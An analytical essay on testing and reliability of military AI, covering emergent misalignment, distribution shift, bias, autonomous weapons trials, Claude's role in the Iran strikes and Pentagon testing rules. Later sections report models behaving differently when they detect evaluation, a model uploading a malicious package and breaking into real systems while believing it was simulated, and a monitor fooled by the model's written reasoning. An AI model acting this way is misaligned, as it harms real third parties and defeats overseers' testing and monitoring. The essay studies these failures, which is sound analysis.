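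Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The choice of training data may explain some of the disagreement. Turner and colleagues (2025), whose results support the broader claim, trained models on texts such as bad medical advice. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, and the training had some effect even on a model with only half a billion parameters.

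Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and tested each one. The broad misalignment appeared only after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping earlier often prevented it. In further experiments with medical data, early stopping prevented a spread to untruthful answers in 67 percent of cases. Their conclusion that the effect is an avoidable result of too much training is too strong if a third of the medical cases remained. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also cites an appendix of their study, where early stopping removed the effect in one model but only suppressed it in another.

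Minor features of the data can distort such experiments. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but the researchers later found that a difference in response length largely explained the quick cure. After they evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, they could again push the models through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The scoring method matters too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the measured rate shifted substantially when researchers scored identical answers with a different judge or threshold. Its own, more careful design compares each fine-tuned model with the original, covers eight kinds of bad behaviour, and includes a matched harmless training set for each.

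*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* summarises a 2026 study of three remedies that developers already use. All three made the behaviour rarer, but it still appeared in particular contexts, including in response to entirely harmless prompts. A tester who never tried those contexts would think the behaviour was gone.

These experiments concern language models, which can write about anything. A recogniser that can output only "launcher" or "other vehicle" cannot give malicious advice. The results are more relevant to planning and intelligence tools built on language models, which soldiers may adopt before anyone has tested them for military work. *Benchmark II*, a UNIDIR conference report (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026), describes how tens of thousands of Dutch military personnel began using public language models, which led the defence ministry to develop an isolated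 one. If developers fine-tune such a tool for one task and test it only on that task, they could miss a change in how it behaves on everything else. People who can alter the training data can also plant faults deliberately.

### Experiments on shortcuts and shift

The best experiments on shortcuts and distribution shift are older and use civilian images. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one of which had a much higher rate of the disease. A network could identify which system an X-ray came from more than 99.9 percent of the time, and the source alone helped predict the diagnosis.

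The researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each of two sources. When the rates were equal, the network's performance held up on X-rays from a third hospital system. When one source had ten times the rate of the other, the network did better in tests on X-rays from those two sources, but the gain did not carry over to the third. The network had raised its score by using an X-ray's source as a clue to whether the patient had pneumonia, which did not make it better at diagnosis.

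D'Amour and colleagues (2020), at Google, demonstrated underspecification, in which models that perform equally well in testing can behave differently in use. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random choices made during training. The standard deviation of the classifiers' accuracies was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and about 2.4 points on pixelated versions of the same images. Developers could therefore learn almost nothing from the ordinary test about which classifier would work best with a poor camera.

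To test the effect of distribution shift, researchers built ObjectNet from new photographs of household objects lying on their sides, seen from odd angles or surrounded by clutter. According to UNIDIR's 2021 study, accuracy fell from 97 percent on ImageNet to between 50 and 55 percent on ObjectNet, though nobody had tried to disguise the objects. An enemy who hides launchers under nets and parks them among lorries would make the shift larger.

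### What UNIDIR and SIPRI document about bias

Algorithmic bias means systematic errors that affect some groups, places or kinds of object more than others. By this definition, the recogniser that does badly in towns is biased even if its images contain no people. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), proposes a narrower meaning, which is skewed performance that leads to unjustifiably different behaviour depending on characteristics such as race, gender or class. It uses this meaning because governments have mostly raised bias as a matter of fairness.

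Blanchard and Bruun trace bias to society, to developers' choices and to the way people use a system. Society can skew even accurate data. If an army has watched one district more closely than others, it will have found more fighters there, and a model trained on its records will rate people from that district as more suspicious. Developers add bias when they choose a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what they want to know. Bias can also arise when people use a system in a setting unlike the one its data came from. For example, a threat-detection tool trained on rural data may be inaccurate in a city.

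UNIDIR's 2018 primer on algorithmic bias also includes misinterpretation by users as a source of bias. An officer makes this mistake by reading a detector's "95 percent" as the chance that a particular vehicle is a target, when the real chance may be 16 percent.

The harms that these works document come from civilian uses of AI. UNIDIR's 2021 study cites a test of three commercial face-analysis programs, which misclassified less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men but up to 35 percent of darker-skinned women. It also cites a review of 133 AI systems already known to be biased, of which 44 percent showed gender bias. This figure does not show how common bias is in AI systems generally. The 2018 primer's real cases involve bank loans and predictions of who will commit another crime.

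For weapons, the same works rely on hypothetical cases. Bruun and Marta Bo based SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* on published literature, five interviews and a February 2025 workshop where 15 experts discussed invented scenarios. They describe two ways that bias could harm civilians. A system might misidentify them as targets, for instance if its training data associates groups of armed young men with the enemy and it then detects hunters, or people firing guns at a celebration. It might also fail to detect them. A tool that uses phone activity to estimate how many civilians are present will miss people without phones, and one trained without images of wheelchairs may miss people who use them.

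One workshop scenario involved a weapon that recognises surrender by raised arms. People in some cultures may surrender differently, and surrenders are so rare that the training data would contain few examples of any kind. Data from before a war would also understate the share of people with disabilities, which can rise from about 16 percent in peacetime to as much as 30 percent during a conflict, according to figures cited in SIPRI's report.

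Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, expect bias to take subtler forms in practice than policy debates suggest. That is plausible. The mechanisms that produce bias in civilian systems probably also operate in military ones, since developers use similar methods for both, but the error rates do not carry over. Nobody can use the error rates of face-analysis software to calculate how often a targeting system will mistake a civilian for a fighter. Blanchard and Bruun call the military consequences of bias a relatively underexplored topic.

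The lack of documented military cases is weak evidence that the harm is rare. Armed forces publish little about how their learned components fail, apart from a few disclosures such as a US Air Force trial of a target recogniser. After a strike, investigators may be unable to establish who the victims were, let alone whether a skewed data set contributed to the decision.

### What better data and uncertainty estimates can fix

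SIPRI's report recommends training data that match the place where an army will use the system. Experiments partly support this. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) pasted pictures of birds onto new backgrounds, so that 95 percent of the water birds in the training data appeared over water. A network trained the usual way had an average accuracy of about 97 percent, but only 60 percent on the kind of picture it handled worst. They then changed the training to concentrate on whichever kind of picture had the highest loss, and limited how closely the network could fit individual examples. Accuracy on the worst kind rose to about 85 percent, while the average fell by less than one percentage point.

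That method requires developers to label the background of each picture, so they must already suspect the shortcut. More varied training data can help even when they don't. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 76.2 percent on ImageNet, the same as an older network. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3 percent and the older network scored 32.6 percent. Weapons developers may find it harder to collect such varied data, because the internet has far fewer pictures of another country's missile launchers than of everyday objects such as chairs.

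Developers also have to update their tests. Suppose they add town images to the desert recogniser's training data, and its accuracy rises from 60 to 90 percent in towns but falls from 99 to 97 percent in desert. Where 90 percent of scenes are towns, overall accuracy rises from 64 to 91 percent. On the old test data, which is mostly desert, it falls from 97.05 to 96.65 percent, so developers who kept the old test would reject the better model.

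The companies behind the face-analysis programs released new versions after the results became public. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested them and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen from between 21 and 35 percent to between 2 and 17 percent. The companies may have changed more than their data, so rebalancing may not explain the whole improvement, but the retest shows that developers can reduce a large bias quickly once somebody has measured it.

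Better labels seem to matter more for testing than for training, at least when the errors are random. Rolnick and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one, and a network still learned to recognise handwritten digits with more than 90 percent accuracy. Northcutt and colleagues (2021) estimated that ten widely used test sets had label errors in at least 3.3 percent of their examples on average, and that correcting them could change which of two models looked better. Errors of that size make it impossible to verify very high accuracy, because if 3 percent of the test labels are wrong, a perfect recogniser will appear to be 97 percent accurate.

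A recogniser can also pass doubtful cases to a person. This works if its scores are calibrated, meaning that answers scored at 90 percent are right about 90 percent of the time. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on increasingly distorted images. Every method became less reliable as the distortion grew, even those that were well calibrated on ordinary images. Averaging the answers of several separately trained networks remained the most reliable method, and about five networks gave most of the benefit. Uncertainty estimates are therefore least dependable in unfamiliar conditions, where an operator most needs a warning.

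Good data are hard to obtain. Afina and Mannsperger report the Dutch defence ministry's finding that managing data takes roughly 80 percent of the effort needed to make an AI system work. They describe no measurement behind the figure, so it is best read as an estimate based on experience. SIPRI also notes in its report that an army may have to watch a local population more closely to collect data that represent it well.

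### Whether anyone can predict what a robot will learn

Lin and colleagues argued in 2008 that we cannot predict with reasonable certainty what a robot will learn from experience. If we could, they reasoned, "we would simply program the robot in the first place".

The argument is flawed because someone can know what a model will be able to do without knowing how to write a program that does it. An engineer who trains a network on clear images of handwritten digits can confidently predict that it will read nearly all new ones correctly, but could not write rules that do the same. Developers might also train a model whose behaviour they could have programmed, because training is cheaper.

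Researchers can sometimes make precise predictions about a model before its training ends. OpenAI (2023) reported accurately predicting GPT-4's final loss from smaller models that used no more than one ten-thousandth of the computing power. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on test questions before narrow training. From those recordings, they could predict to some extent how well aligned the models' answers would be afterwards.

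The conclusion of the 2008 argument is better supported than its reasoning. A predicted loss is an average, so it does not show which images a recogniser will get wrong. Zhang and colleagues also knew which effect to look for, whereas *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* says Betley and colleagues had discovered it by accident. Developers can often foresee how well a model will learn the task they set, but are much worse at foreseeing what else it will learn.

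A weapon with a frozen model has finished learning before developers test it, so they do not have to predict what it will learn. They can estimate its failure rate from random trials, as they would for any other program, even if nobody understands the model's parameters. Proofs about neural networks can supplement the trials for a few properties.

UNIDIR (2021) was more pessimistic when it announced Holland Michel's report *Known Unknowns*. It warned that battlefield data will differ from development data, so autonomous systems will have failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". This is probably true of many individual failures, but testers can still anticipate broad kinds of failure, such as those caused by snow, towns or unfamiliar vehicles, and measure each one separately. Afina and Mannsperger distinguish three kinds of testing: reliability testing checks the performance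 a developer claims, robustness testing uses inputs unlike the training data, and security testing covers deliberate attacks. Testing on a random sample from the expected profile provides only reliability testing.

A robot that keeps learning in service, the case Lin and colleagues had in mind, is harder to assess because each update changes the model, much as a patch changes ordinary software. A week of learning in combat therefore weakens the evidence from earlier trials.

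## Trials and wartime use of weapons that rely on AI

One of the few error rates that an armed force has disclosed for a learned component comes from an experimental US Air Force program that looked for missiles in sensor data. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) describes the trial. The program first worked on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When testers switched to a sensor that viewed several missiles from nearly overhead, the program was right only about 25 percent of the time, although its confidence scores implied 90 percent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, blamed the training data, not the algorithm, according to Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021).

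The change of sensor was a distribution shift. The trial has limited relevance today because it involved one experimental program and recognition software has since improved greatly. The software's misplaced confidence was more dangerous than its low accuracy, because an officer who trusted its confidence scores would have planned for a 10% error rate when the actual rate was 75%.

The Pentagon has also compared Maven, its main system for finding and managing targets, with human analysts. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and the analysts 84 percent, according to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeated. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. These figures are old too. Maven's main attraction is speed. Suppose an analyst can check 100 objects in a shift and the software 10,000. At those rates,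 the analyst gets 16 wrong, while the software gets 4,000 wrong and 6,000 right. Whether the army benefits depends on who checks the software's answers before anyone acts on them.

### Boats, drones and battle plans in 2025

In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one of them stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Weeks earlier, an autonomous boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Reuters' *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) quotes a person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software.

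The Navy and the two boat makers, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment. The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product, and Reuters did not report that this product had caused either accident.

Lattice, software from the weapons company Anduril, controls several kinds of drone. In May 2025, more than a dozen boats running Lattice failed to follow their instructions and automatically went idle, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Going idle is a safeguard, so in one sense the software worked, but a stopped boat can still obstruct other vessels, as the collision in July showed.

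In November 2025 two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests, one of them after a nosedive of 8,000 feet, according to a test summary cited in OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that the failures were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, that failing was an intentional part of testing, and that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. This answer is reasonable, since a company that pushes prototypes to their limits should expect some crashes. But both the crashes and the 2,000 hours, which combine tests, demonstrations and deployments, are poor guides to how often the finished drone will fail. Not every failure involves software. In August a mechanical fault damaged the engine of Anduril's Fury, an unmanned fighter, before a planned flight.

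Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because they often lost communications under Russian jamming and could not strike their targets, according to RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Anduril says its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports that around 100 Altius drones were supplied to Ukraine. Both accounts could be true, for example if 30 of those drones hit a target and 70 did not.

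The US Army chose Lattice to control its counter-drone weapons in November 2025. According to a headline collected in OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025), the software had a "perfect killstreak" in a test. That result shows little without the number of drones, because five hits in five tries would support, at 95 percent confidence, only a reliability of at least 55 percent.

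The Air Force also tested AI in 2025 for drafting courses of action, which are alternative plans for an attack. An official said the AI produced more plans, faster, but that people still had to check whether each one would work. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the errors were subtle. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the official's example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud. Catching that error takes someone who knows the weapon and has checked the forecast. The official expected later versions to make fewer such mistakes, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

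### Drones in Ukraine that steer the last stretch

Most small attack drones in Ukraine depend on a pilot who watches the drone's camera feed and steers by radio or fibre-optic cable. The radio link often fails just before impact, because jammers protect the target and because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. Some drones therefore carry software for the last stretch of the flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software tracks that patch of the picture and steers towards it, even if the link fails.

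This task is much easier than finding a target, since a person has already chosen the target. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke with Military Times said it leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

The best-known figures come from Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Bondar reported that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 percent to 70 to 80 percent. At those rates, a unit would use an average of 1.25 to 1.4 drones per hit, down from five to ten.

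An improvement is easy to believe, because the software removes a common cause of failure, but its size is less certain. Bondar's study draws on interviews with people in Ukraine's armed forces, government and drone industry, and it gives ranges rather than flight records. The success rate also depends heavily on which flights are counted. If a unit launches 100 drones, 50 reach the area, 40 lock on to a target and 30 hit it, the success rate is 30 percent of launches, 60 percent of arrivals or 75 percent of lock-ons. A maker of guidance software might reasonably use the last figure, since its product does nothing until lock-on, while a commander ordering drones needs the first.

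Units may also save guided drones for their best pilots or for targets in plain view. They could remove this problem by choosing at random which drones fly with the software switched on and counting every launch. The trial would cause them to miss some targets.

### Claude, Maven and the pace of strikes on Iran

The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on February 28, 2026. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Anthropic's language model Claude through the Maven Smart System, a version of Maven built by the software company Palantir. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Claude and Maven helped the command generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340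 a day.

Maven lets military staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Language models such as Claude supply some of the information it displays. According to Particle News, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged using "a variety of advanced AI tools" but insisted that humans approved the strikes. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* considers the scale and pace of the strikes to be what is new, since the United States had not carried out precision strikes at this rate in its modern history.

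All of these figures measure speed. If a campaign doubles its pace, the number of strikes is the same whether the share of mistakes rises, falls or stays constant.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The strike reportedly killed at least 175 people, about 120 of them children, according to a letter from members of Congress that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults.

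By March 11, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and had found that outdated targeting data might be the cause, The New York Times (2026) reported. Sources told The Washington Post (2026) that the target list probably contained an intelligence error. The school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, and a Defense Intelligence Agency database still marked the building as military, although it had been a school since at least 2016.

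Investigators passed their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by KEYT, a television station carrying CNN's reporting, said the delay that followed was because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had still not ordered an intelligence review that is normally part of such an investigation. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported that members of Congress were demanding the findings that month. In September, PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cited officials involved in the inquiry, but PressTV is Iran's state broadcaster and has an obvious interest in the story.

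The American officials and other sources who spoke to reporters blamed people and old records, not software. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three of them told CNN that the platform used to develop targets displayed repeated warnings that the intelligence needed checking, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". If so, the software's warnings worked as intended. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* attributes the deaths to AI's use of old data, which goes further than the inquiry's known findings.

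The pace of targeting could still have contributed, because staff under pressure to approve a target every minute or two have a strong reason to click past a warning, particularly if most earlier warnings had not mattered. But speed alone does not explain the failure to compare recent satellite pictures of the school with older ones, which would probably have raised doubts because the recent pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. If that comparison takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people, and Central Command could surely have found that many people.

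### Denominators, baselines and records

The error rate can't be calculated from one school hit in 13,000 strikes, because other mistakes may have gone unnoticed. If one strike in 1,000 hit the wrong kind of object, there were 13 such mistakes, and if one in 100 did, there were 130. The Pentagon could narrow that range without reviewing every strike. If investigators checked the targets of 299 randomly chosen strikes against later evidence and found no errors, they could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 percent.

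A National Academies study of Air Force testing noted that users will judge an AI-enabled system against its performance before AI. Outdated records were already causing serious errors then. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers picked the wrong building and military databases failed to show that the embassy had moved there. Neither Minab alone nor the 13,000 strikes are therefore enough to tell whether AI made targeting better or worse. A fair comparison would give planners with and without Maven the same random set of past targets and the same time limit, then count each group's errors.

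The Pentagon holds records that would settle much of what remains in dispute about Minab. They should show whether Claude had any part in ranking the school as a target, which warnings appeared, who dismissed them, and how quickly. By contrast, a Ukrainian drone that loses its link may leave no record of where it went.

### What general-purpose language models add

A missile recogniser performs one task, so testers can at least describe the situations it will meet. Soldiers may ask the same language model to summarise a report, rank targets and write computer code, and testers can infer little about its reliability at one task from its reliability at another. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models should do better, but with a range that wide, a single reliability figure for "the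 model" would mean little. Errors can also be hard to notice, because a fluently written target recommendation with exact coordinates looks equally authoritative whether the coordinates are right or wrong.

Developers also replace language models often. Between July and November 2026, Anthropic's most capable line went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 and then Mythos 5.2. Each replacement weakens the evidence from earlier trials, much as a new release of a fighter's software does. Testers who can score 50 trials a day need six days to complete the 299 trials without a failure that support 99 percent reliability. They would need about 600 days for the 29,956 that support 99.99 percent, and by then the model would be several versions old. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models makes the problem worse. Automatic scoring could greatly shorten testing for tasks with a clear right answer.

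The third difficulty has no counterpart in older weapons software: a model may behave differently because it detects a test. Let q be the rate of harmful behaviour in real use, and let a be the share of tests in which the model recognises the test and avoids the behaviour for that reason. Testers will then observe a rate of

(1 − a)q.

If a is 0.96, harmful behaviour that occurs in 1 percent of real cases will appear in only 0.04 percent of tests, so testers will need about 7,500 clean trials instead of 299 to rule it out.

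Nobody knows the true value of a. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases in the institute's tests. The model did not necessarily act on that possibility. In its own audit, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic offered almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

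### Real systems that models treated as simulated

A model that mistakes a real setting for a test may behave worse instead of better. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

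Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository most Python programmers use to install software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran it from several points with clearer signs that the systems were real, it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

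Anthropic had seen no sign of behaviour this severe in its tests before release. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. In one it has since built, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate on real systems may be higher or lower.

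AISI deliberately allowed internet access in a separate exercise of its own. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Newer Anthropic models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to improved training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

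These were hacking exercises with the usual safeguards switched off, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack. Armed forces, however, do give orders to attack, and they train on the same equipment they take to war, so a planning tool would regularly see a mixture of exercise and real data. A sensible trial would include real-looking orders in an exercise and exercise-looking data in a live system, and count how often the model mistook an exercise for a real operation or the reverse.

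Monitoring gives some protection when testing fails, but it has the same weakness. In a common method, a second AI model reads the first one's actions and written reasoning and blocks anything it judges harmful. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the PyPI attack because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the systems were simulated. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Investigators of a future strike like the one on Minab may therefore have a complete written account of a model's reasoning and still not know why it recommended the target.

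### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to permit any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Two days before the first strikes on Iran, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement that the best current models were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that these weapons might eventually be important for defence and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable.

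A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, answered that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. He also said that the restrictions could jeopardise military operations. If reliability means doing what users require, a model that refuses a lawful order during a battle has failed just as much as one that picks the wrong target. Government lawyers later argued in court that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic replied that it could not do so once the military had installed the model.

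Because people approved the strikes in Iran, Claude's work there fell outside the disputed restriction, and the campaign did not test Amodei's claim. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed later in the year support it to some extent. In those incidents, models attacked the wrong targets over many hours and gave false written justifications. But Amodei gave no failure rate and did not say what rate would be acceptable. The acceptable rate must differ between a gun that shoots down incoming rockets over an empty sea and a drone that hunts for fighters in a town.

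People approved the strike on Minab, so the Pentagon's assurance that people stay involved is weaker than it sounds. Human approval makes a weapon more reliable only if the reviewers have time, current information and some chance of noticing mistakes. Testers can measure this by slipping known errors into a target list during an exercise and counting how many the reviewers catch.

On May 1 the Pentagon went from allowing one company's leading models on its most highly classified networks to allowing eight companies' models. This protects it against a single supplier's refusal. But testers must now keep up with all eight companies' models, and Kane and Chaudhry found no matching increase in the staff and facilities for evaluating them.

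## What evidence the rules require before a weapon is fielded

In their dispute over Claude, neither Amodei nor the Pentagon said what failure rate would be acceptable in a fully autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule for such weapons, doesn't set one either. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers fully autonomous weapons, including those supervised by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

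### What Directive 3000.09 asks testers to show

The directive requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. Together these must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected. Tests or proofs could help show that a weapon meets each of the directive's main demands, but they could not fully establish that it meets any of them.

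| Demand | Evidence that could support it | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon works as anticipated against an enemy who adapts | Random trials in each expected environment, plus attacks by experts playing the enemy | Tactics that nobody tried |
| It keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator | Proof about the code that enforces the limits, plus tests of the clock and navigation | Whether jamming or damage breaks the proof's assumptions |
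| Later changes do not degrade critical safety features | Repeating the old tests, or rechecking a proof | Faults in features that nobody listed as critical |
| Testers analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" | Long runs, unusual combinations and many weapons operating together | Behaviour that needs a combination nobody tried |
| Engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms | A timed exercise with new data | Whether the reprogrammed weapon is better |

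The first requirement is the most important and the vaguest. One programme office could decide that 14 trials without a failure give sufficient confidence, another could insist on 29,956, and both would comply. The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but doesn't specify what level is acceptable.

There is good reason for the directive to omit a single number, since it covers both guns that shoot down rockets and drones that hunt for vehicles. Under the directive, officials must match the standard of testing to the harm that a mistaken attack could do. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so numbers may exist for particular weapons, but outsiders cannot easily check. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions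 Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has been largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

After a weapon's first operational test, testers must check later changes for new "operating states" and examine how the weapon behaves in each one. This is workable if engineers define the states as a few modes, such as searching, tracking, attacking and returning, but impossible if every combination of values in the program counts as a state. Four modes allow 16 transitions, counting those in which the weapon stays in the same mode. A fifth mode, for waiting near a target, adds nine, and testers can try them all. But retraining a learned component can change what a weapon does in every mode without adding a mode or a transition, so testers also need to repeat their trials within each mode.

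### Reviews, exemptions and waivers

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Before fielding, they must verify that testers have assessed its reliability under realistic conditions. They must also verify that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use, a precaution against distribution shift. A new version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or expected surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved.

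Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, though not from testing. These include weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets. Patriot and Aegis would probably qualify when they operate automatically. Crews have decades of experience with both, which is an argument for the exemption, but Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

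The directive covers software only if it is a weapon system. Maven probably doesn't qualify, because it helps people choose targets but does not attack them itself. If so, the directive required no testing of Maven, which helped plan the strikes on Iran. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the definitions, because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

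The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, so Congress may learn of a waiver only after the weapon is in use. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver will last.

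In December 2024 the Pentagon also issued a manual, numbered 5000.101, on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

### Rules for code that AI writes

The Pentagon's instruction on *Accelerated Mission Software* concerns how people produce code. It treats AI-generated code as unverified input and requires the same kinds of review and security testing for it as for code that people write. Harper reported that reviewers must look explicitly for safety problems, logical errors and "subtle bugs". They can show that they looked, but they cannot rule out subtle bugs by reading the code alone.

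Teams must also record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, which provides more useful evidence. If engineers discover that one version of a model often confuses metres with feet, they can find every module it generated and check the units. They can also see whether the same model generated both a module and its tests, in which case the tests may contain the same mistake as the code.

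The instruction also requires each part of the department to set performance benchmarks for AI-enabled capabilities, check them before deployment and monitor them in use. A benchmark can be a number, so this requirement is closer to a measurable standard than "sufficient confidence" is, although whoever sets the benchmark can still choose one that is easy to meet.

### The rewrite that President Trump ordered

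*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so it is unclear what the revision changes.

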